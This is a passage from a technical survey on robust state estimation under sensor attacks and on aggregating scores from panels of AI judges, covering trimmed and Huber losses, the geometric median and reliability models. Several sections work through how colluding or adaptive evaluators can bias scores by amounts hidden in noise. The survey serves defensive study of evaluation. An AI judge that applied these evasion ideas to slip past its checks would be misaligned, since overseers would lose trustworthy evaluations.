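2. Least squares tests whether the readings of these sensors fit a common state.
3. If they don't, the algorithm finds a small group that cannot all be correct.
4. The logic solver rules out every proposal that contains this group and tries again.

When the deletion rule holds, a conflicting group never needs more than k − 2q + 1 sensors. Any k − 2q sensors either conflict with each other or fit only one state, and if they fit one state, one more sensor is enough to contradict that state. In the simulations, using these small conflicts reduced the number of rounds about fiftyfold compared with ruling out one complete proposal at a time.

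Agreement can also shorten the search. If the k sensors still determine the state after any 3q are removed, then k − 2q sensors that agree on a state must all be intact, because at most q of them can be under attack and the remaining k − 3q are enough to determine the true state. For a panel of 13 judges that score every response, with at most four of them bad, five identical reports are enough to determine the answer, because at least one must come from an honest judge.

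*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (Liu, 2025) describes a method that can recover the state when more than half of the sensors are under attack. In one example, an attacker corrupts four of six sensors. Each sensor's readings over four time steps are enough to determine a complete state, so the method calculates one candidate state from each sensor. The two intact sensors give the same state and the four attacked sensors give four different ones, so the repeated state is the correct one.

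This works because the false reports disagree, so it does not overturn the limit of one half. Liu's more general theorem guarantees only that the true state is in a list of candidates, which has 15 entries when four of six sensors are under attack. Liu argues that preventing recovery would be very hard, because the attacker would have to know the system and solve for readings that lead to the same false state. But an attacker that knows the system can simply choose a false initial state and calculate what each sensor would report. Two attacked sensors reporting those values would tie with the two intact ones, and three would outvote them.

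## What if the reliable evaluators are themselves noisy?

Honest evaluators with noisy scores almost never agree exactly, so a group has to count as consistent if its reports are close enough to a single answer. No method can then guarantee recovering the truth exactly. Good methods keep the error proportional to the noise, however extreme the false reports are, but colluding evaluators can still add a bias small enough to be mistaken for noise.

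### How wide the tolerance should be

Suppose three honest evaluators score a response 6.8, 7.0 and 7.3, and two colluding evaluators both report 3.0. If scores must match exactly, the colluders form the largest consistent subset and the estimate is 3.0. Allowing each score an error of up to 0.3 fixes this, because any answer from 7.0 to 7.1 then fits all three honest scores. The median of all five scores is 6.8 whatever the tolerance.

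Too wide a tolerance lets the false scores back in:

| Tolerance | Largest consistent subset | Answers that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 6.8, 7.0, 7.3 | 7.0 to 7.1 |
| 2 | 3.0, 3.0, 6.8, 7.0 | 5.0 |

With a tolerance of 2, the largest consistent group includes both colluders and leaves out an honest evaluator. The three honest evaluators form the largest consistent group at any tolerance of at least 0.25 and below 1.9. The lower limit is half the distance between their lowest and highest scores, and at the upper limit {3.0, 3.0, 6.8} ties with them. This range is wide only because the colluders chose a score far from the truth.

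*TEASER* (2020), a paper on aligning three-dimensional scans, gives an even smaller example. If the scores are 0, 0 and 3 and the tolerance is 2, the answer 1.5 fits all three, so counting fits favors it over 0, even though two of the scores are exactly 0. This happens because counting treats a perfect fit the same as a barely acceptable one.

### Trimmed and truncated least squares

Kekatos and Giannakis model a consistent evaluator's report as A_i x plus random noise with mean zero, independent of the other evaluators' noise. If we know how many evaluators are consistent, we can look for the s evaluators that least squares fits best:

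minimise Σ_{i in S} ‖b_i − A_i x‖² over x and over every group S of s evaluators.

For single scores, statisticians call this least trimmed squares. In the example, s = 3 selects the honest evaluators and gives their mean, 7.03. A wrong s distorts the estimate. With s = 2, the colluders fit perfectly and the estimate is 3. Setting s = 4 adds one colluder to the three honest evaluators and gives 6.03. The search is also slow for large panels because, as with exact enumeration, there are so many groups to check.

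The truncated quadratic loss replaces s with a threshold λ. An evaluator adds ½‖r_i‖² to the loss if its residual is no longer than λ, and ½λ² otherwise. *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* (2022) explains that this amounts to giving each evaluator an on/off switch, so we either keep the evaluator and count its residual, or drop it and add a fixed penalty. If s* evaluators end up within λ, the solution also has the lowest squared error of any fit to s* evaluators.

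For the scores 0, 0 and 3 with λ = 2, an estimate of 0 has a total loss of 2, whereas keeping all three scores gives a loss of at least 3, so the estimate is 0. The truncated loss distinguishes good fits from poor ones, but colluders can exploit this. In the five-score example with λ = 0.3, keeping the honest evaluators gives a loss of about 0.153, which combines their slight disagreement with the penalty for dropping the colluders. Keeping the colluders gives only 0.135, because their identical scores have no residuals. The truncated loss therefore returns 3, although a simple count with the same tolerance returns the honest group. The truncated loss returns the honest group's estimate of 7.03 only when λ exceeds about 0.36.

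Neither loss is convex, and the noisy problem is no easier than the exact one. *Outlier-Robust Estimation* (2020) proves that, under a standard complexity assumption, no algorithm can approximately identify the outliers in every case, even if it is allowed somewhat more than polynomial time.

### A convex version with outlier vectors

Kekatos and Giannakis obtain a convex problem by giving each evaluator an outlier vector v_i, which is zero if the evaluator is reliable:

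b_i = A_i x + v_i + noise.

They then minimise

½ Σ ‖b_i − A_i x − v_i‖² + λ Σ ‖v_i‖

over x and all the v_i. The first term is least squares on the corrected reports. The second charges for each correction, and, as in the sum-of-norms relaxation, charging for length makes many of the v_i exactly zero. Giannakis, Mateos and colleagues (2011), in *USPACOR*, connect this to the trimmed problem. For single scores, charging a fixed price per nonzero correction gives least trimmed squares, so the penalty on length is its convex relaxation.

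We can eliminate v_i by fixing x and finding the best correction for a residual r_i. Among corrections of a given length a, the one pointing in the same direction as r_i leaves the least behind. We therefore only need to minimise

½(‖r_i‖ − a)² + λa

over a ≥ 0. The slope is a − ‖r_i‖ + λ, which gives two cases:

- If ‖r_i‖ ≤ λ, the best length is a = 0 and the cost is ½‖r_i‖².
- If ‖r_i‖ > λ, the best length is a = ‖r_i‖ − λ and the cost is ½λ² + λ(‖r_i‖ − λ) = λ‖r_i‖ − ½λ².

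For single scores this is the Huber loss, a standard tool of robust statistics. For whole evaluators it is a block Huber loss, which behaves like least squares for small residuals and like a sum of distances for large ones. When every evaluator scores every item, an evaluator within λ of the estimate has a pull on it equal to the distance between them, as in a mean. Beyond λ the pull stays at λ, much as in the geometric median.

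The two extremes of λ are therefore familiar methods. As λ approaches zero, the solution approaches that of the sum-of-norms relaxation, and every evaluator with a nonzero residual gets a correction. For a very large λ, the problem becomes ordinary least squares and nobody gets one. In the five-score example, with a nonzero v_i taken as a flag:

| λ | Estimate | Flagged as unreliable |
|---|---|---|
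| close to 0 | 6.80 | every score except 6.8 |
| 0.3 | 6.75 | 3.0, 3.0, 7.3 |
| 1 | 6.37 | 3.0, 3.0 |
| 2.5 | 5.42 | none |

With λ = 1 the flags are correct, but the estimate is worse than with λ = 0.3, because each colluder pulls on the estimate with a force of up to λ. Kekatos and Giannakis point out that once the unreliable evaluators are known, we can estimate x from the others alone. In this example, doing so gives 7.03.

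Reweighting also helps: replacing ‖v_i‖ with log(‖v_i‖ + δ) leads to further rounds in which each evaluator i has its own threshold, λ/(‖v_i‖ + δ). Unflagged evaluators get a very large threshold, so they count in full, while heavily corrected ones have less influence. Starting from λ = 1, one extra round moves the estimate from 6.37 to 6.75.

### Choosing λ

If the noise in each score has standard deviation σ, Kekatos and Giannakis suggest λ = 1.34σ√m. The factor √m is there because m noisy scores produce a residual of typical length σ√m. The constant 1.34 comes from the case of single scores with normally distributed noise, where it makes the estimate nearly as precise as least squares (95% efficiency) when there are no bad evaluators.

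This rule favours accurate estimates over accurate flags. Even if we knew the true answer, normally distributed noise would put 18% of individual honest scores more than 1.34σ away from it. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but lets an attacker distort scores further without being flagged. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) finds the same trade-off in control systems, where guaranteeing robustness seems to require accepting some false alarms.

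When σ is unknown, Giannakis and colleagues suggest estimating it as 1.48 times the median absolute deviation. In the example, the five scores differ from their median by 3.8, 3.8, 0, 0.2 and 0.5. The median of these differences is 0.5, so σ is about 0.74 and λ about 0.99, which flags only the colluders. This is partly luck, because the colluders inflated the estimate of σ, and the honest scores vary much less than it implies.

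We can also solve the problem for a series of λ values and then choose one. If we know roughly how many evaluators are reliable, we can pick the λ that leaves that number unflagged. If we know the noise variance, we can pick the λ at which the unflagged reports vary by that amount. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests a setting on held-out data, doesn't work here because some of the held-out reports are false. *Outlier-Robust Estimation* also presents algorithms that adjust the threshold as they run and don't need a noise bound from the user.

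Having an AI judge score the same response repeatedly gives only a rough lower bound on σ, because it doesn't measure the disagreement between honest judges that remains however many times each one scores the response.

### Solving it by alternating steps

General solvers can handle the convex problem, but Kekatos and Giannakis propose a much faster method, block coordinate descent. It alternates between x and the outlier vectors, because each is easy to find when the other is fixed:

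1. Set every v_i to zero.
2. Subtract v_i from each report and find x by least squares.
3. Compute each residual r_i = b_i − A_i x. Set v_i = 0 if ‖r_i‖ ≤ λ, and v_i = (1 − λ/‖r_i‖) r_i otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the v_i hardly change.

The first pass is ordinary least squares on the whole panel. In the example with λ = 1, it gives 5.42, which is more than 1 away from every score, so step 3 flags all five evaluators. But the colluders' corrections are larger, so the estimate rises to 5.62, then 5.82 and 6.02. As it approaches 6.37, the honest evaluators come within λ of it one by one and lose their flags.

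Because the problem is convex, the steps converge to the global optimum. Each pass takes time proportional to kmn. In the simulations, the method needed an average of 16 passes with strong noise and 30 with weak noise, and it ran in about a thousandth of the time a standard solver took.

### Simulations with noise

In *Robust Layered Sensing*, Kekatos and Giannakis simulated 16 sensors, as in their noise-free tests, but gave the reliable sensors a noise variance of 0.1, about a tenth of the signal's. Over 1,000 runs, least squares, l1 regression and the Huber loss applied to single readings generally had larger estimation errors than the methods that treat each sensor as a whole.

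The sum of norms did reasonably well with many bad sensors but comparatively worse as more sensors became reliable. Like a median, it ignores much of the information in good scores. With normal noise and no bad evaluators, the median of a large panel has 57% more variance than the mean. The block Huber loss was slightly better, and one round of reweighting made it accurate both with and without bad sensors.

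The advantage grew when the noise was correlated between readings and the method was given the correlations. The usual remedy is to transform the data to make the noise independent, but this spreads each bad sensor's error over many equations. The outlier vectors avoid this problem because they still represent each sensor's error separately.

A second simulation tested whether the methods could identify the reliable sensors. It had 32 sensors with eight readings each, and 80 unknowns. The noise was stronger, so the signal was only about three times as powerful as the noise. The threshold was λ = σ√m. The table gives the percentage of sensors classified correctly.

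| Method | 16 of 32 reliable | 20 of 32 | 24 of 32 | 28 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 50.0 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| l1 over single equations | 50.0 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Huber loss over single equations | 53.2 | 43.9 | 36.0 | 27.9 | 20.1 |
| Sum of norms | 50.1 | 37.6 | 25.1 | 12.6 | 0.1 |
| Sum of norms, reweighted once | 55.0 | 44.1 | 31.8 | 18.5 | 5.3 |
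| Block Huber | 68.7 | 73.9 | 79.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| Block Huber, reweighted once | 72.6 | 82.8 | 90.7 | 96.1 | 99.1 |

Kekatos and Giannakis again judged least squares, l1 regression and the sum of norms by a cutoff of 10⁻⁴, and noise alone makes nearly every residual longer than that. Even a benchmark that knew the reliable sensors in advance scored zero when all 32 were reliable. The three methods' low figures mainly show that a test with an unrealistically small tolerance rejects nearly every sensor, reliable or not, so their estimates may still have been useful.

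A more demanding baseline is to accept every sensor, which would be right 87.5% of the time when 28 sensors are reliable and 100% when all 32 are. The plain block Huber method does worse in both cases because its threshold is about the typical length of a reliable sensor's noise, so it flags many reliable sensors. The reweighted version beats the baseline except when all the sensors are reliable, where it scores 99.1%.

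Giannakis and colleagues compared the single-score version with RANSAC, which fits small random samples. In tests with 100 scores, ten unknowns, a known noise variance and one reweighting, their method stayed accurate when up to 40% of the scores were bad and deteriorated gradually beyond that. RANSAC broke down as the share of bad scores grew, even with 10,000 samples. In all these tests the bad reports were random.

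### What an attacker gains from noise

Without noise, an attacker either defeats a method or achieves nothing. With noise, an attacker can also partly succeed. For example, suppose a large panel scores one response. The honest scores are normally distributed around the truth with standard deviation σ, and 20% of the evaluators collude to report very low scores. The panel's median is then the 37.5th percentile of the honest scores, which is 0.32σ below the truth. If 40% collude, it is 0.97σ below. The shift is proportional to σ and doesn't increase if the colluders report even lower scores.

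Adding evaluators doesn't remove the shift if the bad fraction stays the same. *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ1-penalized Huber's M-estimator* (2019) finds a similar pattern when there are many unknowns but only a few are nonzero. Its error bound has one part that shrinks as the number of scores grows and another that is proportional to the bad fraction. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can achieve a better rate.

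Candès and Randall (2006), in *Highly Robust Error Correction by Convex Programming*, study single scores that all contain small errors, while some also contain gross errors of any size. Their method minimises the l1 norm of the gross errors, subject to a limit ε on the combined length of the small ones. For a random matrix with orthonormal columns, and a small enough fraction of gross errors, they prove that with high probability

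‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ Cε/√(1 − γ) + ‖x_ideal − x‖,

where x̂ is the estimate, C is a constant and x_ideal is the least-squares estimate from the same scores without the gross errors. The size of the gross errors doesn't appear in the bound. Without small errors, ε is zero and recovery is exact.

They tested the method on 512 scores of 256 unknowns, reversing the sign of 10% of the scores. After a final least-squares step to correct for underestimated gross errors, the median error over 500 runs was 1.39 times the ideal error and 1.24 times the error of an estimator given the locations of the corrupt scores. But those locations were chosen at random, not by an attacker.

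In *Attack-Resilient State Estimation in the Presence of Noise*, Pajic, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) extend the previous section's noise-free theory of attacked sensors to noisy ones. Their first estimator picks the state that leaves the fewest sensors unexplained when every reading may be off by up to a known noise limit. They prove that its worst-case error grows linearly with that limit.

Suppose a panel scores one response, a majority of the evaluators are honest, and every honest score is within Δ of the truth. The estimate is within Δ of at least as many scores as the truth is, so it also fits a majority. The two majorities share at least one evaluator, whose score is within Δ of both the truth and the estimate, so the estimate is at most 2Δ from the truth. With several unknowns and k evaluators, of whom at most q are unreliable, at least k − 2q evaluators fit both the truth and the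 estimate. The error bound then depends on how precisely the least informative group of k − 2q evaluators determines the unknowns.

Pajic and colleagues also find a linear bound for the sum-of-norms relaxation, but their explicit formula covers only a special class of systems and may greatly overstate the error. In simulations of 100 random systems, the count-based estimator's largest error was 16% of its bound. Random attacks rarely come close to the worst case, but the researchers could construct attacks that reached it for systems with one or two unknowns. The estimator in *Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements* (2026), which applies to a class of nonlinear systems, likewise has an error bound that depends on noise and disturbances but not on the attack.

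### Small biases that escape identification

Even when the error is bounded, we may not be able to tell which evaluator caused it. Pajic and colleagues give a test that never flags an intact sensor and always flags a sensor under a large enough attack. Applied to single scores, their formulas guarantee detection only when an evaluator shifts its score by more than 8Δ. With Δ = 0.3, a shift of up to 2.4 points could go undetected. This threshold is cautious, but no test can reliably separate a small bias from noise on a single response.

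Suppose the two colluders in the five-score example report 7.6 instead of 3.0. With a tolerance of 0.3, the largest consistent subset becomes {7.0, 7.3, 7.6, 7.6}, which includes both colluders and excludes the honest evaluator that reported 6.8. Its mean is 7.38, compared with 7.03 for the three honest scores. If the honest scores are all within 0.3 of the truth, any answer that fits three of the five scores is within 0.6 of the truth. But the 0.35 increase in the mean is enough to rank this response above one that should score 7.2.

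Large attacks are easier to handle than small ones. *System Identification under Noise and Attack Regimes* (2026) uses the Huber loss to learn how a system behaves, and finds that the error shrinks with more data if every attack is large compared with the noise. Part of the error remains when attacks are smaller, because they overlap with the noise.

A bias that is hidden by noise in a single score can become detectable over many scores. In *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) check groups of k − q sensors by comparing their average squared residuals over time with what noise alone would produce, and accept the first group that passes. With enough data, an attack that passes this test can raise the average error only slightly above what the same sensors would have without an attack.

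Suppose two judges have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, and one always adds 0.4 to its scores. Over 100 responses, the average difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.035, so the bias is obvious. The bias doesn't prove bad faith, since honest judges can also be consistently strict or lenient. Mishra and colleagues assume that honest noise averages zero, that its statistics are known and that the same sensors are under attack throughout. Their guarantee concerns the average error over the whole record, so judges that inflate only a few important scores could still pass.

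## How well does robust aggregation work on panels of AI judges?

Replacing the average with the geometric median protects a panel of AI judges against a minority that fails, but the benefit depends on how the judges fail. In experiments with injected errors, the geometric median reduced the panel's error about 540-fold when failed reports could lie far outside the scoring scale, by about 19% when failed reports were random extremes on the scale, and only slightly when they were zeros. A three-judge panel tolerates only one failure per item. Methods that learn how far to trust each judge can do better than equal weights, but without human labels they can't correct a bias that most of the judges share.

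### From averaging to the geometric median

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The panel took a majority vote to mark answers right or wrong, but averaged scores from 1 to 5 because three judges often had no clear majority. Its ranking of chatbots had a correlation of 0.917 with the human ranking, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4 and 0.883 for the best panel members. The panel also cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo.

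Part of GPT-4's disadvantage came from its instructions. On one dataset, telling it not to overthink raised its agreement with humans from 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect. The panel scored 0.76.

Some studies still average their judges' scores. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) needed more than 10,000 diagnostic evaluations and averaged the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. The three judges agreed so closely that the median offered no clear advantage. They were also consistently stricter than human experts, a shared bias that neither the mean nor the median can correct.

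Acharya and colleagues keep the panel but replace the mean of the judges' scores with the geometric median. Each judge scores every attribute of a response, so this is the simplest form of the sum-of-norms relaxation. The number of unknowns, n, is the number of attributes, which is one to five in their tests. The Weiszfeld iteration takes microseconds, so it adds almost no time to running the judges.

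### When averaging goes wrong

In the model that Acharya and colleagues use, judge i fails on any given item with probability ρ_i. When it fails, it can report anything. Otherwise, it reports the truth x plus random noise with mean zero and a typical size of at most σ per attribute. The bad fraction ρ is now the average of the ρ_i and must be below one half. The basic model also assumes that the judges err independently.

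Let μ_i be the average report of judge i when it fails. Its overall average is then (1 − ρ_i)x + ρ_i μ_i, so the panel's mean has a bias of

(1/k) Σ ρ_i (μ_i − x).

A single judge can make this bias arbitrarily large. To shift the mean by B, judge i need only report a value kB/ρ_i away from the truth whenever it fails. Adding judges doesn't limit the bias, because the failing judge can move its reports further from the truth in proportion to k.

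This proof works only if reports can be arbitrarily far from the truth. If one of three judges fails 10% of the time, its failed reports would have to be off by 30 points to bias the mean by one point. On a scale from 0 to 4, a report can be off by at most 4 points, so the bias on any attribute is at most 4ρ. At the average rates of unreadable output given earlier, 0.59% and 3.38% on two benchmarks, the bias is at most 0.02 and 0.14 points. The smallest judge, with its 33% failure rate, could bias the mean of three judges by up to 0.44 points.

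These figures are averages over many items. On a single item where one of three judges fails, the mean can still move by up to 1.33 points, enough to change which response wins.

The judges' natural output contained no scores far outside the scale. In the released data, every score on one benchmark was between −1 and 4 on a scale of 0 to 4, and every score on another was within its scale of 1 to 5. A parser can also reject any score outside the scale.

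### What the geometric median guarantees

The guarantee for the geometric median rests on a geometric fact. If at least a fraction 1 − ρ of the reports lie within a distance r of the truth, then the geometric median lies within

r(1 − ρ)/√(1 − 2ρ)

of the truth, wherever the other reports are.

The balance of forces from earlier sections explains the constant. Suppose the geometric median is at a distance D from the truth, with D greater than r. From there, all the good reports lie in a cone around the direction of the truth, so each one pulls towards the truth with a force of at least √(1 − r²/D²). Each bad report can pull away with a force of at most one. The forces can balance only if

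(1 − ρ)√(1 − r²/D²) ≤ ρ,

and solving for D gives the bound. The constant is 1 when ρ = 0, 1.11 at 30%, 1.34 at 40% and 3.6 at 49%. For three judges with one failure, it is 1.15. If two of the judges are within 0.5 points of the truth, the estimate is therefore within 0.58 points, whatever the third judge reports.

Acharya and colleagues then bound r for random reports. Some honest reports will be unusually noisy, and on some items more judges than average will fail. To allow for this, they add a slack h to ρ, with ρ + h below one half. With probability at least 1 − e^(−kh²/2), the error is at most

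(1 − ρ − h)/√(1 − 2ρ − 2h) × σ(3.6√n + √(8 ln(2(1 − ρ)/h))).

This guarantee is very weak for small panels. With three judges that never fail, it holds with a probability of at most 31%. The distance bound is loose even for large panels. For five attributes scored from 0 to 4, with σ = 0.5, ρ = 0.1 and h = 0.2, the bound is about 6.8, although no two reports can be more than 8.9 apart, and reaching 95% confidence takes 150 judges. Acharya and colleagues did not try to find the best constants. For a panel of three, the geometric fact above is more informative than the theorem.

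### Why more judges don't shrink the bound

The number of judges affects the probability but not the distance r, because r measures how far individual reports lie from the truth, and adding judges doesn't bring those reports any closer.

A mean improves with more judges because their errors cancel, but errors don't always cancel in a median. Suppose the truth is 3, four fifths of honest reports are 3.25 and the rest are 2. These reports average 3, as the model requires, but the median of a large panel is 3.25 even if no judge fails. If honest noise is symmetric, the median of a panel without failures approaches the truth as the panel grows. But if a fixed fraction of judges fail, they can keep the median away from the truth on a panel of any size.

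Acharya and colleagues claim in their ICML 2026 abstract that the error falls in proportion to σ√(n/k), which would shrink to zero as judges are added. They withdraw this claim as incorrect in the full paper, noting that the error they observed plateaued instead.

They also prove a lower bound. For some constant c > 0, no method can guarantee an expected error below

cσ(√(n/k) + ρ/(1 − ρ)).

The first term comes from honest noise and shrinks as the panel grows, but the second comes from failures and doesn't shrink. Suppose that judges give one score each, honest noise is normal and 20% of reports are bad. If two possible truths are 0.64σ apart, the bad reports can make up the difference between the two sets of honest scores, so the panel's reports look the same in both cases. Any estimate must then be off by at least 0.32σ in one of them. In the previous section, colluding judges who made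 up 20% of the panel shifted the median by the same amount, so for single scores and large panels, no method has a smaller worst-case error than the median.

With pass/fail verdicts, the geometric median is the same as a majority vote, so using it gains nothing. Lago, Castellana and Nemše (2026), in *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems*, point out that the results of Acharya and colleagues don't carry over to their setting, where a panel votes and the aim is to reproduce the decision of a larger population of judges. But they find a similar limit on what a larger panel can achieve. If 20% of the judges always vote for the wrong side, more than 62.5% of the honest judges' votes must go to the right side for it to win a majority, however large the panel is.

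### Tests with injected errors

Acharya and colleagues tested the methods with 13 open-weight judges, from 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, on three benchmarks:

- HelpSteer 2 has 1,000 responses that people scored from 0 to 4 on five attributes.
- UltraFeedback has 1,000 responses that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 5 on four attributes.
- HelpSteer 3 has pairs of responses with a single score from −4 to 4 for how much better one is. Acharya and colleagues describe a set of 2,017 pairs, but their summary of the data lists a sample of 100 for the evaluation.

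The experiment used four panels of three judges each. Each judge's report on each item was replaced with a false one at a chosen rate, from 0% to 50%. Error was measured against the reference scores using root-mean-square error (RMSE), which gives extra weight to large errors.

| Injected report | Failure it imitates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Unreadable output | Mean and geometric median within about 0.3 of each other |
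| Scale reversed, so 4 becomes 0 | A judge that scores the opposite of the truth | Mean and geometric median within about 0.3 of each other |
| Lowest or highest score at random on each attribute | Confusion between attributes | At 30% on HelpSteer 2, error of 1.18 for the geometric median and about 1.45 for the mean |
| Random values far outside the scale | A parser that returns a meaningless number | At 40% on HelpSteer 2, error of 9.2 for the geometric median and 4,951 for the mean |

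The 540-fold improvement comes from the last row, but an error of 9.2 is useless on a scale from 0 to 4, since always answering 2 would do better. The geometric median failed because at a 40% failure rate, at least two of the three judges fail on 35% of items, and bad reports are the majority on those items.

The panel in the third row has 38 billion parameters in total. Under the same corruption, Mistral Large 3, a single judge with 675 billion parameters, had an error of 1.55, since nothing could compensate for the 30% of its reports that were false. The panel's mean also had a lower error than Mistral Large 3, but most of the panel's advantage came from the geometric median.

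Without injected errors, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and the median increase across the tests was 0.9%. The mean also did slightly better when the injected reports were the reference scores plus unbiased noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. In that test, all the methods improved as the researchers replaced more reports with these noisy scores, which implies that the real judges were less accurate than the noisy scores.

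### Why zeros are a hard case

Acharya and colleagues attribute the small gap in the first two rows to errors that leave the mean unchanged. But a score of zero lowers the mean whenever the true score is positive. A better explanation may be that two failed judges often agree.

Suppose three otherwise perfect judges each independently report zero with probability p. If one fails, the mean loses a third of its value and the geometric median stays correct. If two fail, the mean loses two thirds and the geometric median drops to zero. The geometric median has a lower average squared error than the mean only when p is below 1/6. With a true score of 3 and p = 0.3, its RMSE is 1.39, compared with 1.20 for the mean.

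In the same example, however, the geometric median is exactly right far more often than the mean. It is right on 78% of items, while the mean is right only on the 34% where no judge fails. The better method therefore depends on whether one large error is worse than several small ones.

Random extremes are easier for the geometric median because two failed judges rarely give the same report.

The natural failure rates were mostly well below 1/6. At 3.38%, two of three judges would fail together on only about 0.3% of items if their failures were independent. The geometric median handles this easily, but leaving out an unreadable report or asking the judge again, instead of entering zeros, is simpler and also works. The program can do either because it can detect when a judge's output is unreadable. Acharya and colleagues dropped the unreadable reports in their tests without injected errors.

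### Three judges and a deliberate attacker

None of the injected errors came from an attacker that reacted to the other judges. The reversed scores depend on the true answer, but they usually lie far from the honest reports, and the geometric median works best against such distant errors.

An adaptive attacker could exploit disagreement between honest judges. Suppose the true score is 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and two honest judges report 2 and 4. A third judge that knows both scores can put the median anywhere between 2 and 4, but can only move the mean between 2 and 3.33. The median protects the panel well when the honest judges are close together, but here it gives the attacker more control than the mean does.

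Acharya and colleagues recommend about three judges for panels like theirs, because the judges' errors are correlated and adding more judges reduces the noise very little. But larger panels are less likely to have a majority of failed reports. If each report fails independently 30% of the time, failed reports outnumber good ones on 22% of items with three judges, 16% with five and 6% with 13.

Their experiments used at most four judges, so they couldn't show much of this benefit. The geometric median can withstand one failure with three or four judges, but needs at least five to withstand two.

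### Taking the median of each attribute

A simpler alternative is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the ordinary median of each attribute separately. If more than half of the judges report exactly the same correct scores, both this method and the geometric median return those scores. The geometric median therefore has an advantage only when the good reports differ or are not a majority.

The coordinate-wise median can be better than the geometric median when each judge fails on a different attribute. Suppose the true scores are (3, 3, 3) and the three judges report (0, 3, 3), (3, 0, 3) and (3, 3, 0). On each attribute, two of the three judges are right, so the coordinate-wise median is (3, 3, 3). The geometric median is (2, 2, 2), because it treats each report as a single point and no report is entirely correct.

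In the tests, the coordinate-wise median stayed close to the geometric median on three of the four kinds of error but did worse on random extremes. Acharya and colleagues explain that a judge that confuses attributes may give scores that each look plausible but together are far from the truth.

Items on which two judges fail probably also contribute to the difference. Suppose the true score is 2 on all five attributes and one judge reports this. The other two each report a random extreme, 0 or 4, on every attribute, and happen to agree on three. On each of those three attributes, the geometric median has the smallest error, at 1.06 points, compared with 1.33 for the mean and 2 for the coordinate-wise median.

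### Learning how reliable each judge is

The geometric median handles each item separately, so a judge that failed on the last 50 items has as much influence on the next item as a judge that got them all right. Other methods use the judges' scores on all items to estimate how reliable each judge is.

The classic method for verdicts such as pass or fail is the Dawid-Skene model, which the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. One common way to fit it is as follows:

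1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate how often each judge passes items that should pass and fails items that should fail.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item should pass.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

The model can give a minority's verdict the higher probability. Suppose a judge that is right 90% of the time votes to pass a response, and two judges that are each right 60% of the time vote to fail it. If passing and failing are equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of passing are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, so there is an 80% probability that the response should pass. A majority vote would fail it, and so would the largest consistent subset.

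The method still relies on the majority in one respect. Swapping "pass" and "fail" in the inferred answers and reversing every judge's error rates fits the votes equally well. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the model to LLM judges, chooses the version that agrees better with the majority votes. The model also assumes that judges err independently once the correct answer is fixed. When they don't, better aggregation helps only a little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that established methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

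### A jury model for comparisons

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, argue that Dawid-Skene is less suitable when judges compare pairs of responses and each pair receives few judgments. They extend the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that response a beats response b depends on the difference in quality, x_a − x_b. In their version, judge i gives a probability of about

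1/(1 + e^(−(x_a − x_b)/τ_i)),

where the scale τ_i describes how sharply that judge distinguishes between responses. If the difference in quality is 1, a judge with τ = 0.5 gives the better response an 88% chance of winning, while a judge with τ = 2 gives it only 62%. The method estimates all the qualities and scales together by maximum likelihood, without human labels. If every judge had the same scale, the result would be the same as averaging the judges' probabilities before fitting the model.

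Qian and colleagues tested the method with eight open-weight judges of at most 9 billion parameters on SummEval (news summaries), Topical-Chat (conversational replies), and NovelEval (passages that may help answer a question). They used only seven of NovelEval's 21 questions because the judges' preferences on the others were close to random. The table gives the rank correlation with human scores, multiplied by 100.

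| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | NovelEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of winning | 45.2 | 54.6 | 43.6 |
| Bradley-Terry, all judges equal | 49.4 | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Bradley-Terry, learned reliability | 50.5 | 59.9 | 46.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, Gemma-2-9B alone | 50.4 | 59.4 | 45.3 |

On SummEval and Topical-Chat, most of the improvement over averaging came from fitting one consistent ranking, and learning the judges' reliability added only 1.1 and 1.4 points. Qian and colleagues tested only the improvement over averaging for statistical significance, so some of the gain from learning reliability may be due to chance.

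The best single judge did almost as well as the whole jury. On Topical-Chat, when the model used only which response the judges preferred and ignored their stated probabilities, Gemma-2-9B alone scored 63.7, while the jury with learned reliability scored 60.2. Without human labels, nobody would know for certain that Gemma was the best judge. The learned scales gave a useful indication, since the correlation between 1/τ_i and a judge's accuracy was 0.72 on SummEval and 0.67 on Topical-Chat.

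The correlation with internal consistency was even higher, at 0.90 and 0.93. Qian and colleagues measured consistency by how rarely a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A judge that always prefers the longer response never produces such a cycle, but it can still be wrong. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges are consistent and share a bias, their method can't distinguish them from a correct majority.

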